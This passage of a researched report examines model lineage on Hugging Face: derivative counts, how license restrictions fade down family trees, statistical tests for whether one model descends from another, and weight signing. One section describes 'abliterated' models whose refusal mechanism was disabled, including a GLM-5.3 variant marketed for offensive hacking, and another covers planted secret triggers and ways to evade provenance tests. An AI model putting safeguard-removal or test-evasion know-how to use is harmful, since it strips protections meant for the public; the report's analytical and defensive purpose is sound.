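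Researchers can assemble these tags into family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, by Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg, does this for 1.86 million models. One of its trees starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 recorded descendants. Eighteen came directly from Granite 3.1, five through fine-tuning and the rest through quantization. Only two of those 18 had descendants, but the tree reached five generations. If IBM found a flaw in Granite 3.1, it could use the tree to find the 146 repositories to warn.

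If an uploader leaves the parent field blank, their model and any models built on it can be missing from the original model's recorded descendants. Suppose someone fine-tunes Llama for medical use without naming Llama as the parent, and 40 other people then build on the medical model and fill in the field correctly. The 41 models form a separate tree with the medical model at the top, and none appears among Llama's descendants.

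Models often have little documentation. About a third of the models in the 2025 census had no model card, and the median card among the rest was about 238 words long. Models further down the family trees had shorter cards, which were more often generated automatically.

Software can recover some missing links from model cards and model names. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a snapshot of all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. Its software read the tags, searched model cards for phrases such as "fine-tuned from", and looked for the endings that people often add to the names of quantized models. It found 1,033,781 links between parent and child models.

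Every model with a known parent accounts for at least one of those links, so more than half of the repositories have no known parent. Some of these models are originals, but the record doesn't show how many. To check their software, the researchers had GPT-5 read the tags and cards of 417 repositories. The software found about 94% of the parents that GPT-5 found, but it also named a parent for about 30% of the repositories where GPT-5 found none. GPT-5 read the same public documentation as the software, so this check can't reveal undocumented parents.

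The field also contains only what the uploader chose to write, which may be wrong. Checking it requires comparing the models themselves.

These trees omit variants made by prompting and private copies, such as those in a closed repository or on a hospital's server. They also don't show which apps are running a model. Hugging Face counts downloads, but the counts don't measure use, because a single download can supply a chatbot with a million users and one company's automated systems may account for thousands of downloads.

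### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face published its latest model count on November 30, 2026, in its fall report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026). The site has over three million public models, including more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

According to the summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives and gained 180 to 210 a day during the first seven months of the year. At 200 a day, the total would have reached about 170,000 by the end of October, so the pace seems to have held. Google's models came second in the summer, with 82,506 derivatives. Qwen had 4.7 times as many as Llama.

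Third place went to Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune copies of other developers' models, many of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. A model that a hobbyist builds from one of the Qwen copies is at least two steps removed from Alibaba's original. It is recorded as a descendant of that original only if both the hobbyist and Unsloth have listed the model they started from.

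Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba put the number of Qwen derivatives at over 300,000, about twice Hugging Face's figure. Alibaba may be including other platforms or using a broader definition of a derivative. Either way, a regulator asking for the number would get very different answers from the developer and the largest platform.

Incomplete records can still reveal a lot. Most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organizations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's summary of the summer report in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Some organizations had fine-tuned or quantized the models, and others had only converted them to another format or adapted them to particular chips. A buyer who looked only at the publisher's name could easily miss the models' Chinese origin.

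The same article reports that 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. With 2.96 million public models at the end of July, that 1.5% is about 44,000. A platform that can't test everything could reasonably start with those, although that is still a lot to test. Testing only those would also miss a rarely downloaded model that someone has built into a popular product.

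### Licenses that change along the way

Some licenses require anyone who modifies a model to name the base model. Meta's license for Llama 3.1, for example, requires anyone who publishes a model made with Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name, display the words "Built with Llama" and include a copy of the license. The naming rule also covers models distilled from Llama. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 license, which requires people who modify the model to keep existing copyright notices but doesn't require them to put "Qwen" in the new model's name.

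A naming rule gives a second record of the parent if the parent field is blank. It works only if modifiers follow it, and many don't even keep the parent's license. Laufer and colleagues found that licenses tend to change from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones, which allow almost any use, or to copyleft ones, which require derivatives to stay open. For instance, models with the Llama 3 license tend to have descendants labeled Apache 2.0.

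This surprised the researchers, since one might expect people to copy the parent's license or add restrictions. They suggest that modifiers' preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply with licenses. Carelessness could also explain some of it. If a template fills in a common license automatically, a modifier may publish the model without comparing that license with the parent's.

Changing a derivative's license label doesn't cancel the original developer's terms. But a company that downloads a Llama derivative marked Apache 2.0 may not know that Meta's terms apply, especially if the parent model field is also blank.

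Searching for the model with the most similar metadata is an unreliable way to identify an unrecorded parent. Laufer and colleagues compared models' metadata, such as their licenses, languages and tasks, and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more alike than a parent and its child. The closest match could therefore easily be a sibling.

### How quickly restrictions disappear from view

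Xu and colleagues measured what happens to license terms that restrict harmful uses. Their software searched for phrases such as "must not" near mentions of subjects such as surveillance, malware and hate speech. In a test on 200 licenses, it found 91% of those that contained such restrictions, and 96% of the licenses it flagged contained them.

The researchers then started from models that had such restrictions and no known parent, and followed their family trees downward. At each step they measured the share of descendants that still had visible restrictions. The share fell by half about every 1.31 steps, which gives the formula:

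share with visible restrictions = 0.5^(steps ÷ 1.31)

For one step, the exponent is 1 ÷ 1.31, or 0.76, and the result is about 59%. Each further step multiplies the share by 0.59, so it falls to 35% after two steps, 20% after three and 7% after five. These figures come from a fitted curve, not separate measurements, but the fit is close (R² = 0.98). Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all showed a substantial decline.

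Suppose a developer's license forbids using its model for surveillance. Someone fine-tunes the model for police reports, a second person merges the result with another model, and a third quantizes the merged model. Based on the curve, a police department checking the last repository's license would have only about a one in five chance of finding any restrictions on harmful use.

Merging seems to make the loss of use restrictions slightly more common. Xu and colleagues examined 3,304 merged models with at least one restricted parent. Of those with both restricted and unrestricted parents, 6.6% got a permissive license, compared with 4.5% of those with only restricted parents. The researchers couldn't rule out that this small difference was related to the age of the repositories.

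None of this measures how many people break the rules. Xu and colleagues stress that an obligation can still apply after it disappears from the public record. Someone who modifies a model may also know and follow the original terms without repeating them on the new model's page.

### How often the record settles the question

The same study also measures the share of models that outsiders can audit. A model counts as auditable if they can work out from the public record which restrictions apply to it. A model is not auditable if its own license or an ancestor's is missing or unrecognizable, or if it merges parents with conflicting terms and there isn't enough evidence to resolve the conflict.

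A model can therefore be auditable without visible restrictions, for example if its license is clear and permissive and its ancestors' licenses are clear. A model whose permissive license contradicts its parent's terms can also be auditable, because an auditor can see the contradiction.

Xu and colleagues applied this measure to 133,812 descendants of 1,916 restricted models. All the original models are auditable by definition, but only 38% of models one step down are. The share is sometimes above 50% between the second and fourth steps, then drops to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh.

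Only 38% of models are auditable after one step, although 59% still show restrictions according to the fitted curve. The curve counts pairs of an original model and a descendant, so a merged model with several restricted ancestors can count more than once, while the audit counts each model once. A model with visible restrictions can also fail the audit because another of its ancestors has no license.

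The recovery after the first step is harder to explain. People may prefer to build on well-documented models, in which case most second-step models would come from the better-documented part of the first step.

Xu and colleagues define the governance horizon as the step at which the auditable share falls to 20% or less, which is step seven. A 10% threshold also gives seven steps, and a 30% threshold gives six. But a 40% threshold gives only one, because the auditable share is already down to 38% at the first step. The record is less dependable than a seven-step horizon suggests. Most derivatives are only a few steps from the original, so the 38% at the first step affects far more models than the 9% at the seventh.

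### A comparison with Python packages

Records don't have to decay like this in every open system. Xu and colleagues compared Hugging Face with PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software packages. A package usually relies on other packages and lists them in a file that software reads.

The researchers started with packages under the GPL, a strict copyleft license, and scored the licenses of packages that depended on them, directly or indirectly, from 0 (fully permissive) to 1 (the GPL). The average score fell from 1 to 0.53 after one dependency step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. An exponential curve like the one for AI models fits these numbers badly (R² = 0.13).

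Xu and colleagues conclude that openness itself isn't the problem. A Python package continues to list the software it depends on, partly because it may not work otherwise, whereas a fine-tuned model runs without any record of its parent. That record is therefore kept only if each person who modifies the model repeats it.

That explanation is sensible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because it sets the share of AI models with visible use restrictions against the average strictness of software licenses. The strictness of Python licenses also drops a lot at the first step, about as much as the fitted curve for AI models, but then levels off.

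### What a platform could require

Xu and colleagues also simulated three rules that Hugging Face could introduce for models without a recognizable license:

- **Strictest parent:** the model gets the strictest license found among its ancestors.
- **Agreement:** the model inherits a license only if its ancestors' known licenses agree.
- **Mandatory declaration:** every model must end up with a definite status. It inherits one from its ancestors if possible, and otherwise the platform treats it as restricted.

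The table shows the average number of steps before the auditable share drops to 20% or less, depending on how many of these models the platform covers.

| Models covered | Strictest parent | Agreement | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 19.8 |
| 100% | Over 30 | Over 30 | Over 30 |

With partial enforcement, mandatory declaration works best. Many of the unlicensed models have no ancestor with a known license, so the other two rules have no license to pass on. These models also make the status of their descendants unclear. At full enforcement, all three rules extend the horizon beyond the simulation's 30-step limit.

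The average of 19.8 steps is a poor guide to what would happen on a real platform. Chance determined which models the simulated platform covered, and at 75% coverage the results ranged from 8 steps to over 30.

Part of mandatory declaration's advantage also comes from the default of marking models as restricted. The simulation counts a model's status as settled once the platform marks it this way, even though nobody has found out what the original developer wanted. This cautious default may be good policy, but it provides no evidence of where the model came from.

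The simulation takes the known family links as given, but a modifier can avoid an inherited license by leaving the parent field blank, because the platform then has no parent from which to carry over a license. Xu and colleagues recommend combining mandatory declaration with records that don't depend on what modifiers choose to disclose, such as a registry of derivatives.

### Models with their safeguards removed

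Hugging Face can also remove models that break its rules. In November 2026, the AI news site Transformer examined how Hugging Face handles models that their makers advertise as no longer refusing requests. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 of these in July, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Their tags included "uncensored", "heretic" and "abliterated". Abliteration builds on a 2024 finding that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request. Disabling that part makes the model much more willing to answer.

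The 6,500 models are about 0.2% of the public models on the site, but the count depends on what uploaders choose to advertise. It leaves out models that lost their safeguards by accident during ordinary fine-tuning and models whose makers did not disclose the loss. Some of the labeled models may also refuse more requests than their makers claim.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, a model without safeguards doesn't necessarily fit that description. Someone may have made it for legitimate security research, or just to get fewer refusals.

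In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model. The version had no safeguards, and the person who made it had explicitly marketed it for offensive hacking. Another version by the same person, also without safeguards but with a less explicit name, was still available in November to users who accepted certain conditions. They were also advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, a model family whose training material Moonshot had filtered to limit hacking skills.

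Explicit marketing doesn't fully explain the takedown, because another GLM-5.3 derivative stayed up even though it was described as built for offensive cybersecurity. Its makers claim to have tested it on writing working ransomware. Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed one such model and not others, but the company did not respond.

These models could do serious damage. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

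Opinions differ on whether platforms should host models whose safeguards have been removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing them, told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but thinks that offering the finished models to everyone is different. Woodward has a point, because removing safeguards is cheap but takes some skill, whereas downloading a ready-made model takes almost none.

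Enforcing a stricter policy would be hard. If Hugging Face banned the word "abliterated", uploaders could stop using it, and the platform would lose its easiest way of finding these models. It would then have to test whether models refuse harmful requests and decide how many refusals are enough. Models that have never had safety training would be hard to classify, because they may also comply with such requests.

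Malware is easier to deal with because a scanner can look for a hidden program without judging how the model answers. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26. Five contained malware that could give an attacker control of a Windows computer. People had downloaded them 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and one copy was still available through the model source Ollama.

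Deleting a model can also break the record of its lineage, because the parent fields of any models derived directly from it then point to a repository that no longer exists. Xu and colleagues discarded references they couldn't match to a model in their snapshot, so a branch below a deleted model could look like a new family. A platform could avoid this by removing the files but keeping a page with the model's name and parent.

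### Nvidia's planned purchase

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which holds the largest public record of model lineage, for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026) announced the agreement on September 3 in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The deal has not closed, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that it still needs regulatory clearance.

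Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that Hugging Face will remain open to models from every developer and won't require Nvidia's chips. The announcement mentions improvements to safety and model evaluation, but not the parent field or the content policy. Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models. If the deal goes through, Nvidia will set the rules for recording who built on whose model while competing with many of those developers.

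## How to test whether one model descends from another

If whoever modified a model leaves the parent field blank or names the wrong parent, an outsider has to compare the models themselves. The best test depends on whether the tester has both sets of weights, some of the models' internal signals, or only the suspect model's answers.

These tests infer descent from similarity. The tester measures how similar two models are, then works out the p-value, which is the probability that two unrelated models would be at least that similar. A p-value of 0.01 means a chance of one in a hundred. For a few tests the p-value can be derived mathematically, but for most the tester has to estimate the risk of a false match from a sample of unrelated models.

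### Comparing both sets of weights

A lightly fine-tuned model has nearly the same weights as its parent, but it isn't obvious how close two models' weights must be before coincidence becomes implausible. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by looking at the order of the models' hidden units.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small components that respond to different patterns in the input. If two units swap places and keep their connections, the model gives the same answers. Chance at the start of training influences which unit responds to which pattern, so in two separately trained models, unit 1 of the first is no more likely to resemble unit 1 of the second than to resemble unit 700. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place.

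The test compares every unit in a layer of one model with every unit in the same layer of the other. It finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity, then checks how closely that pairing follows the original order. Two layers of ten units can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, all equally likely if the models are independent, so the pairing would match the original order exactly by chance about once in 3.6 million tries. Real layers are much larger, which allows far smaller p-values. The result is valid whatever data the models were trained on.

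Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the test gave extremely small p-values for all 69. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The team also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

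Someone can defeat this test by shuffling a fine-tuned model's hidden units, which doesn't change its answers. The team built a second test that runs both models and matches units by their activity instead of their position. This test also works on models with different architectures, and it identified which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1-8B to start the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Related pairs had p-values of almost zero, even after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch. The p-values for 141 unrelated pairs were spread out as they should be, but the second test has no mathematical guarantee.

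### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A much simpler comparison of weights led to a public dispute in 2025. Huawei released its Pangu Pro MoE model on June 30 (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). On July 4, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models using four tables of weights in each layer, which control how the model relates words to one another. The paper calculates how widely the numbers in each table are spread (the standard deviation) and plots the results from the first layer to the last, giving four curves per model. It then measures how closely one model's curves match another's, with 1 meaning an identical shape.

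Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs in a comparison of twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Known derivatives had curves much like their parents', including a Qwen model that Alibaba had converted to a mixture of experts. HonestAGI accused Huawei of making Pangu by the same kind of conversion.

The match is suspicious, but it's weak proof. Yoon and colleagues gave no false positive rate, and twelve models are too few to estimate a low rate. Correlations within the Qwen family ran as high as 0.9, which they attributed to natural variation among models with a common infrastructure and method. They also think the curves partly reflect a model's architecture, so two companies that made similar design choices might get similar curves without sharing any weights.

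Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on July 5 that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Critics had also found a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Pangu's code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reports. Huawei said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. That could explain the notice, since a developer can use Qwen's code without using its weights.

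A former employee claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025). HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy survived.

None of this settled whether Pangu came from Qwen. Anyone with both sets of weights could try Zhu and colleagues' second test, since it allows for different architectures. But Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times as many as Llemma's extra training used, so a negative result might not rule out that Pangu came from Qwen.

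### Reading internal predictions

Some tests use signals from inside a model without comparing the weights. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) uses the predictions that a model has formed shortly before its final layer. The researchers gave each model 250 unfinished prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded the 20 most likely next tokens. For each prompt, they divided the number of tokens on both models' lists by the number on at least one of them. Two lists with 10 tokens in common score 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33.

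The tests covered 32 models from nine families. The table shows the average scores for pairs of models with a documented relationship, and the last row shows the average for unrelated pairs.

| Relationship | Pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, trained separately | 3 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 |
| Same lineage group, different sizes | 36 | 0.38 |
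| Same developer, successive generations | 30 | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

Models that shared only their training data scored as more similar to each other than fine-tuned models did to their bases. Part of the gap comes from shared vocabulary, and correcting for that brings the top two scores to 0.35 and 0.33. The fine-tuned models in the second row had also changed a lot, because DeepSeek trained them on answers from its R1 model. By comparison, Qwen2.5-32B and its ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 0.81. Still, a high score could easily come from shared training data.

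Wu and colleagues also searched 33 candidates for the base models of five R1-trained models. The correct base was in the top two every time but came first only once. In two cases, an instruction-tuned sibling ranked higher. The method is useful for making a shortlist, as the researchers recommend.

### Comparing answers

A tester who can only send prompts to a suspect model can still check how often its answers match those of its supposed parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) built a statistical test on this idea in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They used random short prompts with no obvious continuation, because almost any model would complete a prompt like "To be or not to" with "be", so a match would not be evidence of descent.

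The tester gives the same prompts to the suspect model, the claimed parent and several control models known not to be the suspect's ancestors, then compares the first token of each answer. Suppose the suspect's first token matches the claimed parent's on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the most similar control's on 480. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value below one in a billion. If the suspect matched the parent on only 500 prompts, the p-value would be about 0.19, which is no evidence of descent.

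The tester repeats the calculation for every control, and the parent has to beat them all. More comparisons make a false positive more likely, so the thresholds are stricter. With ten controls and an overall error limit of 5%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005, the next at most 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two Hugging Face collections totaling more than 600 models. In the table, precision is the share of claimed parent-child links that were correct, and recall is the share of real links that the test found.

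| Prompts | Precision, 1–4 billion weights | Recall | Precision, under 1 billion weights | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Testing with more prompts reveals more real links but lowers precision, because with enough prompts even a slight similarity becomes statistically significant, including one that comes from similar training data. The p-value only concerns whether the suspected descendant agrees more with the claimed parent than with the control models, so it isn't the probability that the two models are unrelated.

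The test's result therefore depends heavily on the choice of controls. If a tester compares two independent medical models and uses only general chatbots as controls, the medical models may look related because both specialize in medicine. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones.

Prompt format can also ruin the comparison. A base model usually receives plain text, while a chatbot's software wraps each message in a template. *STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) found that the agreement test did little better than guessing across its main benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.556. When every model received plain text, the AUROC was 0.988.

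Stemma tests whether one model descends from another by looking for shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions, a bit like catching a student who has copied. From 3,000 questions, the software picks 40 that the parent answers wrongly, confidently and consistently, and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. The tester gives these to the suspected descendant, with the options in four different orders, and counts how often it makes the parent's choice. In one example, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B matched its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model matched on 10.

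On 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. It also did well when the researchers added system prompts or retrieved documents. Testing a suspect model took 38 seconds. The tester needs the parent model's internal scores for each answer option, but only text from the suspect. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't test Stemma against people trying to evade it. Stemma's questions come from a public collection, so someone modifying a model could train it to answer them differently.

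### Using the order of the training data

Shared training data can make the results of all the answer-based tests described so far misleading. The parent's developer can avoid this problem by using the order of the parent's training data. Language models retain data from late in training slightly better than data from early in training, and the difference survives fine-tuning. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment that has been written over but keeps traces of the older text.

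The developer takes a sample of training texts and notes when the parent was trained on each one. It then scores each text by the probability the suspect model assigns to it. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the developer can subtract an unrelated model's score for the same text. Finally, it checks whether texts from later in the parent's training tend to get higher scores.

If the developer shuffled the training data at random, as is common, an unrelated model can correlate with that order only by chance. Even a model trained on exactly the same texts will have seen them in a different random order. The developer can calculate how much correlation to expect by chance. In principle, it could shuffle the position labels thousands of times and count how often a random order fits the suspect model as well as the real order does. That count gives a valid p-value without control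 models or assumptions about the texts.

The correlations are typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 texts has a p-value of about 0.16, which is too high to rule out chance. Over a million texts, the same correlation would be almost impossible by chance.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data. All but six had p-values of about one in 100 million or less. They also found that a popular Pythia model seems to have been trained on a different version of the dataset from the one listed in its official documentation.

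A related test needs only text generated by the suspect model. The developer repeats the last part of the parent's training several times, with the data in a different order each time, then checks whether the parent assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. This can work with a few hundred tokens. In small-scale experiments, though, it stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the amount of data used to train the parent.

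The main drawback is that outsiders rarely have the ordered training data. Many developers of open-weight models don't publish their data, partly for fear of copyright claims. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order of only a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. Without such disclosure, a court or regulator would have to rely on a test run by one of the parties.

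### Planting a mark in advance

A developer can also plant an identifying mark in a model before releasing it. For example, the developer can train the model to answer a strange, secret phrase, called a trigger, with a particular random string, then try the phrase on suspected descendants. An unrelated model is very unlikely to produce the same string.

A watermark is a pattern in the model's writing. Before each word, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favors one of them. Someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favored words in a text. This suits hosted models, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can generate text without that software.

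Developers can build some watermarks into the weights instead, but Kuditipudi and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning often destroys them. The evidence on triggers is less clear. Kuditipudi and colleagues consider a memorized string an effective test, while Yoon and colleagues argue that existing marks often do not survive long periods of further training. Both teams were promoting alternatives to planted marks. A trigger's survival probably depends on the particular mark and the amount of retraining, so a developer would have to test the two together before relying on it.

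A mark also has to stay secret. If a developer reveals the trigger to prove its case against one company, others can train their copies not to respond to it. The developer also can't add a new mark to copies that people have already downloaded.

### One suspect and thousands of candidates

The tests are more reliable when someone already suspects a particular parent. If an investigator compares a model of unknown origin with 5,000 candidates, one of which is the real parent, Stemma's error rates imply an 88% chance of flagging the parent. But the test would also flag about 1% of the other 4,999 candidates, or about 50 models. If the real parent isn't on the list, the investigator still gets about 50 false matches.

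If a test has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, running it on 100 unrelated models will produce at least one false match about 63% of the time. An accuser who tests many models and publishes only the best match can therefore make a coincidence look convincing.

With 5,000 candidates, the investigator could keep the overall risk of a false match at 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 5,000, or one in 100,000, for each comparison. Stemma's benchmark has only 672 unrelated pairs, far too few to confirm a false-match rate that low. The tests with exact p-values are much better suited to this. A p-value of one in 100 million from the palimpsestic test would remain convincing after 5,000 comparisons, but the investigator would need ordered training data for every candidate.

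*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that assesses all the candidates together. It checks whether any candidate is closer to the suspect model than chance would explain. If so, it moves the closest one into a set of likely ancestors and repeats the check on the rest until none stands out. The final set can be empty or contain several models, such as a parent and a grandparent.

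Qiu and colleagues prove that, with enough prompts, the set of candidates their method selects will include every true ancestor at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. They tested the method on 455 models with up to 3 billion weights, using 100,000 prompts per model. When two of 50 candidates were real ancestors, the set contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average.

The guarantee covers only missed ancestors, so the set can still include models that aren't ancestors. In practice, it also depends on true ancestors being measurably closer to the tested model than other models are, which may not hold after heavy retraining. The largest candidate lists had 100 models, which is enough to check a model against the best-known base models but is a small fraction of the models on Hugging Face.

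### Working out which model came first

Similarity between models A and B doesn't show how they are related. A may be B's parent or its child, or both may descend from a third model. Release dates can help, but a company may release an old model late or never release an intermediate one.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) infers the direction of descent between models from what each has learned. If a developer trains a base model on math problems and then trains the result on translation, the final model should assign higher probability than the base does to examples from both tasks. Compared with its direct parent, the math model, it should assign higher probability mainly to translation examples.

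For each possible parent and child, the software measures the change in fit on every task and calculates a score:

score = largest gain − the larger of the second-largest gain and the largest loss

If translation improves by 0.5 from the math model to the final model and math stays the same, the score is 0.5, which suggests that the math model is the direct parent. Comparing the base with the final model might show gains of 0.5 in translation and 0.4 in math, for a score of 0.1. Swapping the math model and the final model turns the gain in translation into a loss and gives a score of −0.5. The software then picks the family tree with the highest total score.

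The test used 25 small trees of seven or nine models each. Given the examples used for fine-tuning, the method identified the correct parent 74% of the time. With similar examples that the models hadn't trained on, this fell to 56%, slightly better than the 51% for a method based on matching answers. Always guessing the base model as the parent was right 32% of the time.

Ogawa and colleagues tested the method under favorable conditions. They specified which model was the base and which tasks might have been used. No model was missing from any tree, and every fine-tuned model had just one parent. Real family trees on Hugging Face have gaps and merges, and many of the training datasets are private. The method also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to given answers, which many chatbots don't provide.

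### Distilled and merged models

Tests may give different results for a distilled model because they don't all use the same definition of descent. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one was trained entirely on the other's answers. By that definition, their test would correctly find no link between a distilled model and its teacher. But Meta's license for Llama 3.1 extends to distilled models, so that result wouldn't prove compliance with the license.

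Tests based on models' answers can detect a teacher's influence, but they may mistake it for a parent's. When Wu and colleagues searched for the base of a 14-billion-weight model trained on R1's answers, the closest match was a different model with the same teacher, and the correct base was a close second.

Merged models are hard to trace because they can inherit different parts from different parents. Nikolić and colleagues' basic test checks one claimed parent, and their version for many candidates identifies only the most similar one, so it would miss a second parent. With access to the weights, Zhu and colleagues can test individual layers. That should help when someone has taken whole layers from different models, but it's less clear how well it works when every weight is an average of the parents' weights. Stemma's benchmark includes merged and distilled models, but its 87.8% detection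 rate is for all kinds of derivative combined.

### Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5

In March 2026, the coding-software company Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming its base model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Moonshot's Kimi models and pressed Cursor for an explanation. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees who investigated the model.

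Both companies then confirmed the connection. Moonshot said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that Kimi K2.5 provided "the foundation" for Composer 2 and that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

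The companies' statements settled the question of descent, and Moonshot's also answered the suspicion that Cursor had used the model without permission. They didn't excuse Cursor's silence at launch, which drew criticism.

A statistical test might not have worked well here. By Robinson's estimate, Cursor used about three times as much computing as the base model had needed, so many of the original traces could have faded. Customers also had no weights to compare. Moonshot, however, could have run a palimpsestic test if it had kept a record of its training order and could get enough answers from Composer 2. Fireworks AI didn't need a test, since Cursor had trained and run the model on its platform.

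## Signed weights, bills of materials and registries

Naming a model's parent when making a derivative is much easier than working it out afterwards. Several groups have proposed ways to create such records as people train, change and deploy models, and China already requires such records for many services offered to the public.

### How signing works

A hash can identify a file. SHA-256, a common hashing method, produces a 64-character hash whether the file is a letter or a 16-gigabyte model, and changing a single weight in the model produces a completely different hash. The hash doesn't show who published the file.

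A digital signature also identifies the file's publisher. The publisher keeps one key secret and makes a matching key public. It signs the file's hash with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine and belongs to that file.

A language model usually comes as several files, including the weights, the settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers all of them with one signature. Signing software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. Before loading the model, a user's software checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest.

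The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, with contributors from Google, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others. Nvidia has used it since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in NGC, its catalog, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has integrated the format into Google's model-sharing site Kaggle, where it worked on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it could introduce signing on a far larger platform.

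A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since the publisher signed them. If the model already had a hidden flaw, the signature will still be valid. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) points out that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication. It recommends signing as early as possible and says a second signature at publication is worthwhile.

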